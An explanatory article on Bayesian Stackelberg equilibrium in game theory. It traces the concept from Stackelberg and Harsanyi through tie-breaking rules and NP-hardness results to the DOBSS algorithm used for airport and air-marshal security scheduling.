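# Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium: choosing a defence when the attacker's type is unknown

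## Before 2006: commitment, hidden types and the equilibrium that joins them

A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies when a defender chooses a policy first, without knowing which type of attacker will come, and the attacker studies that policy before acting. The defender assigns a probability to each possible type, works out how each would respond to any given policy, and commits to the policy with the best average result. That policy and the types' responses to it make up the equilibrium.

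The best-known uses are in physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs that rely on models of this kind. ARMOR places police checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to commercial flights.

In the basic model, the defender and attacker meet once. If the same attacker returns, its earlier moves are evidence of its type, but a defender who fixed its policy beforehand may be unable to use that evidence. The central question about the concept is how much the defender loses as a result. The answer depends on two ideas much older than the equilibrium. The first is that a player can gain by moving first and being unable to take the move back. The second is that a player can reason about an opponent's unknown aims by treating them as the outcome of a lottery.

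### Leader and follower

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg set out the leader-follower model in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium). In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) describe his model as perhaps the first in game theory to deal with commitment. Von Stackelberg started from Cournot's older model of duopoly, in which two firms selling the same good choose their output at the same time.

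Suppose that the price of the good is 12 minus the total output of the two firms, and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 units, sells them at a price of 4 and earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output while the other's stays at 4. Each firm's output is therefore a best response to the other's, and a combination of mutual best responses is a Nash equilibrium.

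Now suppose one firm fixes its output first and the other sees it before choosing. If the leader produces q, the follower's best response is to produce half of 12 − q. The leader does best by producing 6, to which the follower responds with 3. The price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 instead of 16, while the follower's profit drops to 9. The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its choice. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would rather cut its own output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who expected that cut would produce more than 3, and the leader would lose its advantage.

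A firm can commit to a quantity, but a guard who commits to standing at one door lets the thief choose another. Commitment in security therefore usually means commitment to a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each available action, rather than to a pure strategy, which picks one action for certain. The thief may know that the guard covers the front door three days in four without knowing where the guard is today. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that randomising helps only if followers see the leader's long-run distribution of actions and not the particular draw. A thief who can see the guard before choosing a door can pick an unguarded one, whatever the probabilities were.

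*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) opens with a small game that quantifies the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays a, which gives the leader 1 more than b in either column. The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to b, the follower prefers d (2 against 0) and the leader gets 3. The leader does even better by committing to an even mix of a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so chooses d, and the leader expects 3.5, the average of 4 and 3.

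The leader can improve on the even mix. Let p be the probability of a. The follower expects p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so d remains a best response as long as p is no more than 2/3. While the follower plays d, the leader expects 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which rises with p. The leader should therefore choose p = 2/3, which gives it 3 2/3. Just above that value, the follower switches to c and the leader's payoff drops to about 1 2/3. Under the best commitment, the leader plays b a third of the time, even though a would give it a higher payoff each time, because playing b any less often would make the follower switch.

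von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, worked out how general this advantage is. They studied two-player games with finitely many actions. In almost all such games a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy has a single equilibrium payoff, and that payoff is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. In the exceptional games, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, because the result depends on what an indifferent follower does. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, later gave a complete analysis that includes those exceptions.

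Korzhyk and colleagues give a short proof of the comparison with Nash equilibrium. A leader can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower then chooses among its best responses to that strategy, and if it breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir found that this advantage is not guaranteed with three or more players.

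### Types and the common prior

Von Stackelberg's leader knows what the follower wants. John Harsanyi studied games in which players lack such knowledge in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, an article published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. In the first part, Harsanyi (1967) attributed the slow progress on these games to an infinite regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, its choice depends on what it expects them to be. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, then on what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks player 1 expects, and so on without end. When these expectations are written as probabilities, each one after the first is a distribution over the other player's possible distributions.

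Harsanyi solved this by replacing the game with an equivalent one. He gathered a player's private characteristics into an "attribute vector", and each possible value of that vector is a type. In his example, two competing firms do not know each other's costs and financial resources, nor how much the other knows about them. Before play begins, a lottery assigns each player a type. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities, which Harsanyi called the "basic probability distribution" and which are now usually called the "common prior". Because the players know the rules of the new game, including the lottery, the standard methods of game theory apply.

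He also offered a less fanciful picture, in which chance draws each player from a population of different types. This reading is often natural for a defender, since a police force may have records of past attackers. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) allows the prior to be either the leader's own beliefs or something the leader learned by observing a population of followers.

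Types can differ in what they can do as well as in what they want. Harsanyi handled both by treating an action unavailable to a player as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. A defender can therefore include attackers with and without explosives in the same model by giving those without them a very low payoff for every action that needs explosives.

Much of Harsanyi's regress disappears once the defender publicly commits to a policy. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker who has seen the policy does not need to know the defender's payoffs, because the policy alone determines the attacker's best response. The attacker does not need to guess the defender's beliefs either, so only the defender has to reason about types.

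### The definition

Putting commitment and types together gives an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other:

Upper level (defender): choose x to maximise Σθ p(θ) · U(x, b(θ, x), θ)

Lower level (each attacker type θ): b(θ, x) is an action j that maximises V(x, j, θ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the defender's commitment. It consists of a probability x(i) for each of the defender's actions i, and these probabilities add up to 1.
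- θ (theta) stands for a type of attacker, p(θ) is the prior probability of that type, and Σθ means "add up over all types".
- j is an action of the attacker, such as the choice of a target.
- V(x, j, θ) is the payoff that type θ can expect from action j against the commitment x. To find it, take the payoff of type θ when j meets each defender action i, multiply by x(i), and add up the results.
- U(x, j, θ) is the defender's expected payoff in the same situation, computed in the same way from the defender's payoffs.
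- b(θ, x) is the best response of type θ to x.

A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment x that solves the upper-level problem, together with each type's response b(θ, x). *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* and Paruchuri and colleagues give the same definition in matrix notation.

The prior appears only at the upper level, since each attacker knows its own type. The defender chooses the commitment x ex ante, so x does not vary with θ and the same policy must be used against every type. Assuming that each type answers with a single action loses no generality. As Paruchuri and colleagues explain, a type facing a fixed x has fixed expected payoffs, so if a mixture of actions is optimal, every action in the mixture is optimal too.

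Harsanyi's construction allows an analyst to model a defender facing ten attacker types as a game with two players instead of eleven. It merges the types into one follower whose single action is a complete plan, for example "type A strikes target 1 and type B strikes target 2". Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee, which would not hold with eleven players, then applies, so commitment is worth at least as much to the defender as simultaneous play. However, the number of columns in the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of types, which is one sign of how hard the equilibrium can be to compute.

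### One guard, two targets

A single guard protects two targets, covering target 1 with probability x and target 2 with probability 1 − x. One attacker will strike once. With probability 0.6 the attacker is of type A, which gains 3 from target 1 and 1 from target 2 if the target is unguarded. With probability 0.4 it is of type B, which gains 1 from target 1 and 3 from target 2 under the same condition. An attacker who strikes the guarded target gains 0. The defender loses 1 from any successful attack, regardless of the attacker's type or the target.

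The lower level comes first. Target 1 is open with probability 1 − x and target 2 with probability x, which gives each type the following choice:

| Type | Expected gain at target 1 | Expected gain at target 2 | Target 1 is a best response when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3(1 − x) | x | x ≤ 3/4 |
| B | 1 − x | 3x | x ≤ 1/4 |

If x is below 1/4, both types strike target 1 and succeed with probability 1 − x, which is more than 0.75. If x is above 3/4, both strike target 2 and succeed with probability x, which is also more than 0.75. Between these values, A strikes target 1 and B strikes target 2, so the expected loss is 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, or 0.6 − 0.2x. This falls as x rises, so the best commitment is x = 3/4, with an expected loss of 0.45.

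The guard spends more time at the target that the likelier attacker prefers, up to the point where A would switch from target 1 to the less guarded target that B attacks. Under this policy, type B succeeds three times in four. If the defender knew the attacker's type, it would choose x = 3/4 against A or x = 1/4 against B, and lose only 0.25 in either case. Not knowing the type therefore raises the defender's average loss by 0.20. The best commitment also depends on the prior, and jumps from 3/4 to 1/4 as soon as the probability of A drops below one half.

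The two attacker types strike different targets under the best commitment, so a single attack reveals the attacker's type. In a one-round game, the defender learns this too late to use it.

### What an indifferent attacker does

The figure of 0.45 assumes, in the defender's favour, that type A attacks target 1. At x = 3/4, type A expects to gain 3/4 from either target, so it has no reason to prefer target 1. If it chooses target 2, both types attack where the guard is absent three-quarters of the time, and the expected loss is 0.75.

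*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) defines the two standard ways to treat such ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker picks whichever of its best responses is best for the defender, while in a weak Stackelberg equilibrium it picks the one that is worst for the defender. A weak equilibrium may not exist, although assuming the worst seems prudent for a defender.

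The guard example has no best commitment when ties are broken against the defender. The loss is then 0.6 − 0.2x for every x from just above 1/4 to just below 3/4, and it jumps to 0.75 at x = 3/4. The defender can bring its loss as close to 0.45 as it likes but never reach it, so there is always a slightly better policy. Breaking ties in the defender's favour removes the jump and guarantees that a best commitment exists. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) uses the rule for this purpose. The definition above lets b(θ, x) be any best response, so it is incomplete without this rule. "Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium" normally means the strong version, which includes it.

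The usual argument for the strong version is that the defender can break the tie itself. If the guard covers target 1 with probability 0.74, type A expects 0.78 there and 0.74 at target 2, so it strictly prefers target 1, as the defender wanted. The expected loss is 0.452, only 0.002 more than if type A had broken the tie in the defender's favour. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that the same approach works in almost all finite two-player games when the leader can choose any mixed strategy. The leader can then get arbitrarily close to its payoff under favourable tie-breaking, whatever an indifferent follower does.

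This is more reassuring about the payoff than about the policy. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Both examples above show why. While the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts probability from one action to another. The leader keeps shifting in the profitable direction until all the probability is on one action or the follower is about to switch, so a mixed best commitment lies at a point where the follower is indifferent between responses.

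The leader usually loses more than a little from an unlucky tie. Bulinski and colleagues showed that when the leader's payoffs come from a wide range, there is only a small chance of a mixed commitment with a small gap between the leader's payoffs from the good and the bad response. The gap is 2 in the two-by-two game (3 2/3 versus 1 2/3) and 0.30 in the guard example, although their theorem does not strictly cover the guard example because it has two types.

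Bulinski and colleagues add that a leader who moves only slightly away from the switching point is exposed to a slightly careless follower. At x = 0.74, type A gives up just 0.04 if it attacks the wrong target, an error a real attacker could easily make, and the defender's loss would then be 0.74. A wider margin adds little to the defender's expected loss. At x = 0.70, type A expects 0.90 at target 1 and 0.70 at target 2, and the defender's expected loss is still only 0.46, so the defender has little reason to insist on the exact optimum.

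A small change in the defender's policy cannot always make the attacker strictly prefer the target attacked in the strong equilibrium. Guo and colleagues studied defenders who cannot move their guards freely because each guard follows one of a fixed set of schedules, each covering several targets at once. Their example has four targets, four schedules and one guard. In the strong equilibrium, the defender uses each of the first three schedules with probability one third, and the attacker, indifferent between all four targets, is assumed to strike the second. The defender's expected payoff is then −1/3. Yet no nearby policy makes the attacker strictly prefer the second target, because any change that reduces its cover makes some other target even more attractive. With a small adjustment, the defender can achieve a payoff close to −2/3 at best. A quite different mixture, about half on the first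 schedule and half on the fourth, achieves close to −1/2.

Guo and colleagues therefore proposed ranking policies by what the defender can bring about with arbitrarily small adjustments. They named the best policy the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which always exists. In games with schedules of this kind, the strong equilibrium's payoff is an upper limit that the defender may be unable to approach.

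### When the attacker may not be watching

Besides a rule for ties, the equilibrium assumes that the attacker observes the defender's policy, responds optimally, and comes from a known list of types whose probabilities the defender can trust. The last assumption fails when the defender has no reliable prior. Optimal response is doubtful with human attackers, as the guard's thin margin at 0.74 illustrates. Observation distinguishes a Stackelberg game from a simultaneous-move game, and Korzhyk and colleagues examined what happens when it is in doubt.

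Surveillance takes time and money, undercover officers are hard to spot, and an attacker without an informant inside may attack without watching first. The situation is then closer to a game of simultaneous moves, for which Nash equilibrium is the standard solution. Stackelberg and Nash equilibrium generally lead to different policies. In the two-by-two game, the leader should mix a and b if the follower is watching, and play a if not.

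Korzhyk and colleagues define security games as games in which each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard covers it, with cover always helping the defender and hurting the attacker. They proved that in such a game every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then play the Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. Having several Nash equilibria doesn't matter either, because in security games any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

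The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose that a Stackelberg strategy did not minimise it. The defender could then put slightly more cover on every target that the attacker finds most attractive, while keeping those targets equally attractive. The attacker would still strike one of them and the defender would be better off, so the original strategy could not have been the best commitment. The condition on schedules ensures that the defender can always adjust its cover this way.

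Korzhyk and colleagues proved this for a single attacker with known payoffs, so the theorem does not extend automatically to several types. In the guard example, if the attacker cannot see the policy, the only equilibrium again has the guard at target 1 with probability 3/4. Type B strikes target 2, and type A, which is indifferent, strikes target 1 five times in six. Half of all attacks then fall on each target (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5), so the guard has no reason to change the mixture. A guard who is unsure whether the attacker can see the policy should therefore use the same mixture, although the expected loss is 0.5 instead of 0.45 if the attacker cannot.

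Whether the condition on schedules holds depends on the application. It holds trivially at Los Angeles airport, where each dog team covers one terminal at a time. It may not hold for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours that return them to their starting point and cannot easily drop a leg.

Korzhyk and colleagues constructed a game in which the defender does much worse if the attacker is not watching. One guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking. The defender would much prefer an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the attacker is watching, the defender should split the guard's time evenly between the pairs, for an expected payoff of 9.5. Any more cover on the first pair would drive the attacker from target 1 to target 2. If the attacker is not watching, covering targets 3 and 4 achieves nothing, so the defender's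 only Nash strategy is to guard the first pair all the time. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. When Korzhyk and colleagues ran experiments on security games that violate the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was still a Nash strategy in nearly all of them. But when they let the attacker strike several targets at once, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large number of games.

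## 2006 to 2008: computing the best commitment against several types

The guard with two targets has only one number to choose, so finding the best commitment takes a few lines of algebra. A police force with hundreds of possible deployments and several types of attacker needs a general method. In *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a fast method for an attacker of one known type and showed that a fast method for several types almost certainly does not exist.

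### One linear program for each attacker action

The defender's payoff jumps whenever the attacker switches to a different action, which makes it awkward to maximise directly. Conitzer and Sandholm avoided the jumps by taking the attacker's actions one at a time. For each action j, they looked only at the commitments to which j is a best response, and found the one that is best for the defender:

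Maximise U(x, j)

subject to V(x, j) ≥ V(x, k) for every other attacker action k, with the probabilities x(i) non-negative and adding up to 1

When the attacker's action is fixed, the defender's expected payoff U and the attacker's expected payoff V are both linear in the probabilities x(i). This is therefore a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The defender solves one such program for each attacker action and keeps the commitment with the highest payoff. Standard algorithms solve a linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Since there is only one program per attacker action, the whole method also takes polynomial time.

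The two-by-two game from the previous section needs two programs, one for each column. Column c is a best response when the leader plays a with probability p of at least 2/3. The leader's expected payoff is then 1 + p, which reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1. The program for column d gives a higher payoff, the 3 2/3 found earlier, at p = 2/3, so its solution is the best commitment. In some games, a program has no solution because no commitment makes its action a best response.

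Nash equilibria are harder to find, as Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala point out in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). No polynomial-time method is known for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and finding the best one is NP-hard, a term explained below. They add that nothing simpler than linear programming could work for commitment, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best commitment is the minimax strategy, and computing minimax strategies is equivalent to linear programming.

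### One program for each combination of responses

Against several types, a commitment leads to a response from each of them. The list of these responses is a response profile. The same method works if the defender solves one linear program per profile instead of one per action. The guard example has two types with two targets each, and therefore four profiles:

| Type A strikes | Type B strikes | Commitments that lead to this | Expected loss | Lowest loss |
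|---|---|---|---|---|
| target 1 | target 1 | x ≤ 1/4 | 1 − x | 0.75, at x = 1/4 |
| target 1 | target 2 | 1/4 ≤ x ≤ 3/4 | 0.6 − 0.2x | 0.45, at x = 3/4 |
| target 2 | target 2 | x ≥ 3/4 | x | 0.75, at x = 3/4 |
| target 2 | target 1 | none | – | – |

The last profile is infeasible because type A strikes target 2 only if the guard is at target 1 at least three-quarters of the time, while type B strikes target 1 only if the guard is there at most a quarter of the time. Of the other three profiles, the second has the lowest loss, the 0.45 found earlier.

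The trouble is that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of types. If each of n types has m actions, there are mⁿ profiles. Ten types with eight targets each have more than a billion.

Conitzer and Sandholm's method for one type also works without any change if the defender first merges the types into one attacker whose actions are whole profiles, as in Harsanyi's construction. Game theorists call this step the Harsanyi transformation. Each payoff in the merged game is an average over the types, weighted by the prior, so the guard example becomes the following game, with the defender's payoff first:

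| | A at 1, B at 1 | A at 1, B at 2 | A at 2, B at 1 | A at 2, B at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **guard at 1** | 0, 0 | −0.4, 1.2 | −0.6, 0.6 | −1, 1.8 |
| **guard at 2** | −1, 2.2 | −0.6, 1.8 | −0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

In the second column of the first row, for example, type A runs into the guard and type B gains 3 at target 2. Type B comes with probability 0.4, so the merged attacker's expected payoff is 1.2 and the defender's expected loss is 0.4. The infeasible profile is now the third column, which always gives the attacker a lower payoff than the second.

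Merging gives the right answer but makes the game much bigger. Jain, Pita and colleagues, in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security* (2008), give the size of the game behind the Los Angeles airport schedule as 784 defender actions and up to four attacker types with eight actions each. Four separate payoff tables, one for each type, have 25,088 cells in total. The merged table has 4,096 columns and more than 3.2 million cells, and a fifth type would make it eight times larger. The merged table also obscures the useful fact that no type's payoff in the original game depends on what the other types do.

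### Why several types make the problem hard

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the large class known as NP, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe this to be false. The large number of profiles does not by itself prove that the problem is hard, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them.

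The usual way to prove such a result is a reduction, which rewrites a problem already known to be hard as an instance of the new one. Letchford and colleagues used the problem of finding the largest independent set in a network, that is, the largest set of points no two of which are linked. They turned a network of n points into a game with one attacker type and one defender action for each point, and made all the types equally likely. Each type chooses between two actions, A and B. The defender gets 1 if the attacker chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The payoffs of the type that belongs to point v are as follows:

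- Action A pays n if the defender plays the action of point v, and 0 otherwise.
- Action B pays 1 + n² if the defender plays the action of a point linked to v, and 1 otherwise.

This type chooses A only if the defender plays the action of v with probability at least 1/n, since otherwise A gives it less than 1, and B always gives it at least 1. But if the defender also plays the action of a linked point with probability 1/n or more, B gives the type at least 1 + n, which is more than A ever can. Two linked types therefore never both choose A.

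Suppose there are three points in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends. If the defender plays the two end points' actions half the time each, each end type expects 1.5 from A and 1 from B, so it chooses A. The middle type expects 0 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses B, and the defender gets 2/3. To make the middle type choose A, the defender would have to play the middle point's action at least a third of the time. Both end types would then expect at least 4 from B and would choose it. In general, the defender's best payoff is the size of the largest independent set divided by n, so computing the best commitment also gives the size of that set.

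This game is hard for the defender because a policy that attracts one type to the harmless action drives other types away from it. The defender has to find the largest group of types that it can attract with a single policy, and the number of possible groups doubles with each new type.

Letchford and colleagues showed that finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard. They scaled the defender's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and judged an algorithm by the fraction of the best possible payoff that it guarantees. With n types, a simple algorithm guarantees 1/n of the best payoff. It finds the best commitment against each type alone, calculates how each of these n commitments would do against the whole population, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. The guarantee holds because, under the best overall policy, at least one type contributes at least 1/n of the defender's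 expected payoff. The commitment designed for that type earns at least as much from it, and cannot earn less than zero from the others.

In the guard example, the simple algorithm happens to find the best policy because x = 3/4 is also the best commitment against type A alone. It can do much worse in other games. In the reduction game for a network without links, the defender can play all n actions equally often and get every type to choose A, for a payoff of 1. The simple algorithm may instead return a commitment to always play a single action, which gets only one type to choose A, for a payoff of 1/n.

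Letchford and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff, where n is the number of types, even if each type has only two actions. More exactly, none can guarantee a fraction of 1/n^(1−ε) for any constant ε above zero. This rules out a fast method that always comes within a factor of ten of the best payoff, however many types there are. Some methods could still do well on most games, and exact methods could be slow only on some. Letchford and colleagues saw their result as some justification for using exact algorithms whose running time is exponential in the worst case.

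The problem is even harder when the defender has no prior and wants the highest payoff against whichever type is worst for its policy. Letchford and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general tell whether the defender can secure a payoff of 1 or only 0. Their proof starts from a logical formula and gives the defender two actions for each variable, one for true and one for false. Some attacker types prevent the defender from giving substantial probability to both values of a variable. Each of the other types represents one clause of the formula, and the defender gets 1 against it only by giving enough probability to a value that makes the clause true. The defender can therefore secure 1 against every type only if some assignment of values makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

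These results apply when the number of types and the number of defender actions can both grow. If the number of types is fixed, mⁿ is a fixed power of m, so the merged game can be solved in polynomial time, as *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2016) notes. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same is true if the number of defender actions is fixed, because nearly all profiles are then infeasible.

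The guard example shows why. The guard's policy is a single number x, and each type with two targets switches between them at no more than one value of x. Twenty types have at most twenty switching points, which divide the policies into at most 21 intervals. Of more than a million profiles, therefore, at most 21 can occur over a range of policies. With more defender actions, the switching points become flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space. Personnat and colleagues showed that with k defender actions the number of feasible profiles is at most of the order of nᵏm²ᵏ, and that an algorithm can list them all by moving from each region of policies to its neighbours. This works well for a handful of defender actions, but with the airport's 784 the bound is far too large to help.

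### From a quadratic program to DOBSS

Patrol planners needed a method for games with many routes and several types. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007), in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, proposed ASAP, which avoids merging the types. It considers only policies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k for a chosen whole number k, partly because guards find such policies easier to understand and carry out. A year later the same group published DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, in the paper that opens with the two-by-two game. DOBSS removes the restriction on probabilities and finds the exact optimum by solving one program.

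Paruchuri and colleagues built up that program in three steps. The first step deals with a single type and makes the attacker's response one of the things the program chooses. Let u(i, j) and v(i, j) be the payoffs of the defender and the attacker when defender action i meets attacker action j. The variable q(j) is 1 if the attacker chooses j and 0 otherwise, and a stands for the attacker's highest available payoff:

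Maximise Σi Σj u(i, j) · x(i) · q(j)

subject to

- Σi x(i) = 1 and Σj q(j) = 1
- 0 ≤ a − V(x, j) ≤ M · (1 − q(j)) for every attacker action j
- x(i) ≥ 0, and q(j) is either 0 or 1

The second line of constraints ensures that the attacker's chosen action is a best response. The left half requires a to be at least as large as the expected payoff of every action. For the chosen action, q(j) is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so a must equal that action's expected payoff, and no other action can have a higher one. For the other actions, the right-hand side is M, a constant large enough that the right half has no effect.

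Suppose the guard splits its time evenly, so that type A expects 1.5 at target 1 and 0.5 at target 2. The left half of the constraint requires a to be at least 1.5. If the program assigned type A to target 2, the right half would require a to be 0.5, which contradicts the left half, so only target 1 is allowed. When both targets have the same expected value for the attacker, either choice satisfies the constraints, and the program chooses the one that is better for the defender, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

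The second step adds the other types. Each type θ has its own payoffs u(i, j, θ) and v(i, j, θ), response variables q(θ, j) and highest payoff a(θ), but all types face the same policy x. The defender maximises its average payoff over the types, weighted by the prior p(θ). With n types and m actions per type, this takes n × m response variables, whereas the merged game would need mⁿ.

Paruchuri and colleagues proved that treating the types separately gives the same answer as merging them into one attacker. The merged attacker's plan lists one action for each type, and the attacker's payoff is a weighted sum with one term for each type. Each type's action affects only its own term, so the sum is highest exactly when every type chooses a best response.

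The third step removes the products x(i) · q(θ, j), which make the objective quadratic and hard to optimise. Paruchuri and colleagues replaced each product with a new variable z(θ, i, j), the probability that the defender plays i and type θ responds with j. The program then takes the following form, which Casorrán and colleagues give in a slightly tidier version than the original:

Maximise Σθ Σi Σj p(θ) · u(i, j, θ) · z(θ, i, j)

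subject to

- Σj q(θ, j) = 1 for every type, with each q(θ, j) either 0 or 1
- Σi z(θ, i, j) = q(θ, j) for every type and attacker action, with each z(θ, i, j) ≥ 0
- Σj z(θ, i, j) has the same value x(i) for every type
- 0 ≤ a(θ) − V(x, j, θ) ≤ M · (1 − q(θ, j)) for every type and attacker action

The program is now linear, except that the q variables must be 0 or 1. This makes it a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial software can solve many of these quickly.

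Each new variable z(θ, i, j) equals the product x(i)q(θ, j) that it replaces. If type θ does not choose action j, then q(θ, j) is 0 and so is z(θ, i, j) for every i. All the probability must therefore be on the action the type does choose, so z(θ, i, j) equals x(i) for that action. Under the best commitment in the guard example, type A strikes target 1, so z(A, 1, 1) = 3/4 and z(A, 2, 1) = 1/4. Type B strikes target 2, so z(B, 1, 2) = 3/4 and z(B, 2, 2) = 1/4. The other four z variables are zero.

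The third constraint is the only link between the types, and it represents the defender's ignorance of which type is coming. Without it, the program would split into a separate problem for each type. Each of those problems is easy to solve, so the difficulty comes from the constraint.

Software typically solves such a program by branch and bound. It first lets the q variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program whose optimum is an upper limit on the defender's payoff. It then picks a q variable that is not yet 0 or 1, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the process in each. If a branch's upper limit is no higher than the payoff of a policy already found, the software discards the branch and every response profile in it.

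In the worst case, branch and bound discards nothing and DOBSS has to check all mⁿ profiles. Paruchuri and colleagues calculated that each of its linear programs has a size proportional to the number of defender actions times m × n, whereas a linear program for the merged game has mⁿ constraints. As the number of types grows, the first quantity grows linearly and the second exponentially. With the airport's four types, each merged program is smaller by this count (about 4,900 variables and constraints, against more than 25,000 for DOBSS), but the older method must solve all 4,096 of them, while DOBSS can usually skip most of the profiles.

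### How fast DOBSS was

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a patrolling game. A guard visits two houses in a chosen order, and a robber who knows how often the guard takes each route picks one house to rob. If the house is on the route, the guard may catch the robber, and the chance is higher if the house comes earlier. Robber types differ in how they value the goods in each house and how much they mind being caught. The researchers varied the number of houses from two to seven and the number of types from one to fourteen, and generated twenty random games of each size. They ran the tests on a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 processor and stopped any run after 30 minutes.

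They compared DOBSS with ASAP and with two methods that need the merged game: Conitzer and Sandholm's set of linear programs, and MIP-Nash, which finds the Nash equilibrium that is best for the defender. The times for these two methods exclude the merging, which favours them in the comparison.

| Houses | Routes | DOBSS | Methods that merge the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 14 types in less than 0.1 seconds | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds |
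| 3 | 6 | 14 types in less than 10 seconds | at most 7 types in 30 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 14 types in less than 400 seconds | at most 5 types in 30 minutes |

With four houses and fourteen types there are about 268 million response profiles, so DOBSS must have discarded nearly all of them without examining them individually. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of types. It solved almost no games within the time limit when there were more than twelve types with five houses, more than nine with six houses, or more than eight with seven houses.

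Only ASAP was comparable to DOBSS in speed, taking 1.62 times as long on average in the games with five to seven houses. A worse problem, which its authors had not noticed in 2007, was that ASAP often reported that a game had no solution, although every such game has one. It did this in more than 12 per cent of the games with five houses and about 20 per cent of those with seven, and users could not tell in advance which games would be affected. Counting each failure as a payoff of zero, ASAP lost an average of 9.1 per cent of the best payoff with three houses and 13.3 per cent with four.

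MIP-Nash found a policy as good as the best commitment in every two- or three-house game it could solve, so DOBSS's only advantage in those games was speed. With four houses, the best Nash equilibrium gave the defender almost 8 per cent less than the best commitment.

The airport game has far more defender actions than the patrolling games but only four attacker types. Jain and colleagues reported that DOBSS solved it in about 80 seconds, though they still described larger applications as an important challenge. The two sets of results fit the theory that DOBSS can handle hundreds of defender actions when there are few types, but slows down sharply as types are added.

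Part of the slowdown comes from the constant M. While the software lets q(θ, j) take a value such as one half, the right-hand side of the best-response constraint is M/2, which leaves room for responses that are far from the attacker's best. The upper limits are then too optimistic, and the software has to explore branches that it could otherwise discard. Casorrán and colleagues removed M by using a different constraint for every pair of attacker actions j and k:

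Σi [v(i, j, θ) − v(i, k, θ)] · z(θ, i, j) ≥ 0

If type θ chooses j, this constraint requires j to give that type at least as high a payoff as k. If type θ does not choose j, every z(θ, i, j) is zero and the constraint holds automatically. Letchford and colleagues had already used the same constraint in the appendix to their 2009 paper, as a simplification of DOBSS.

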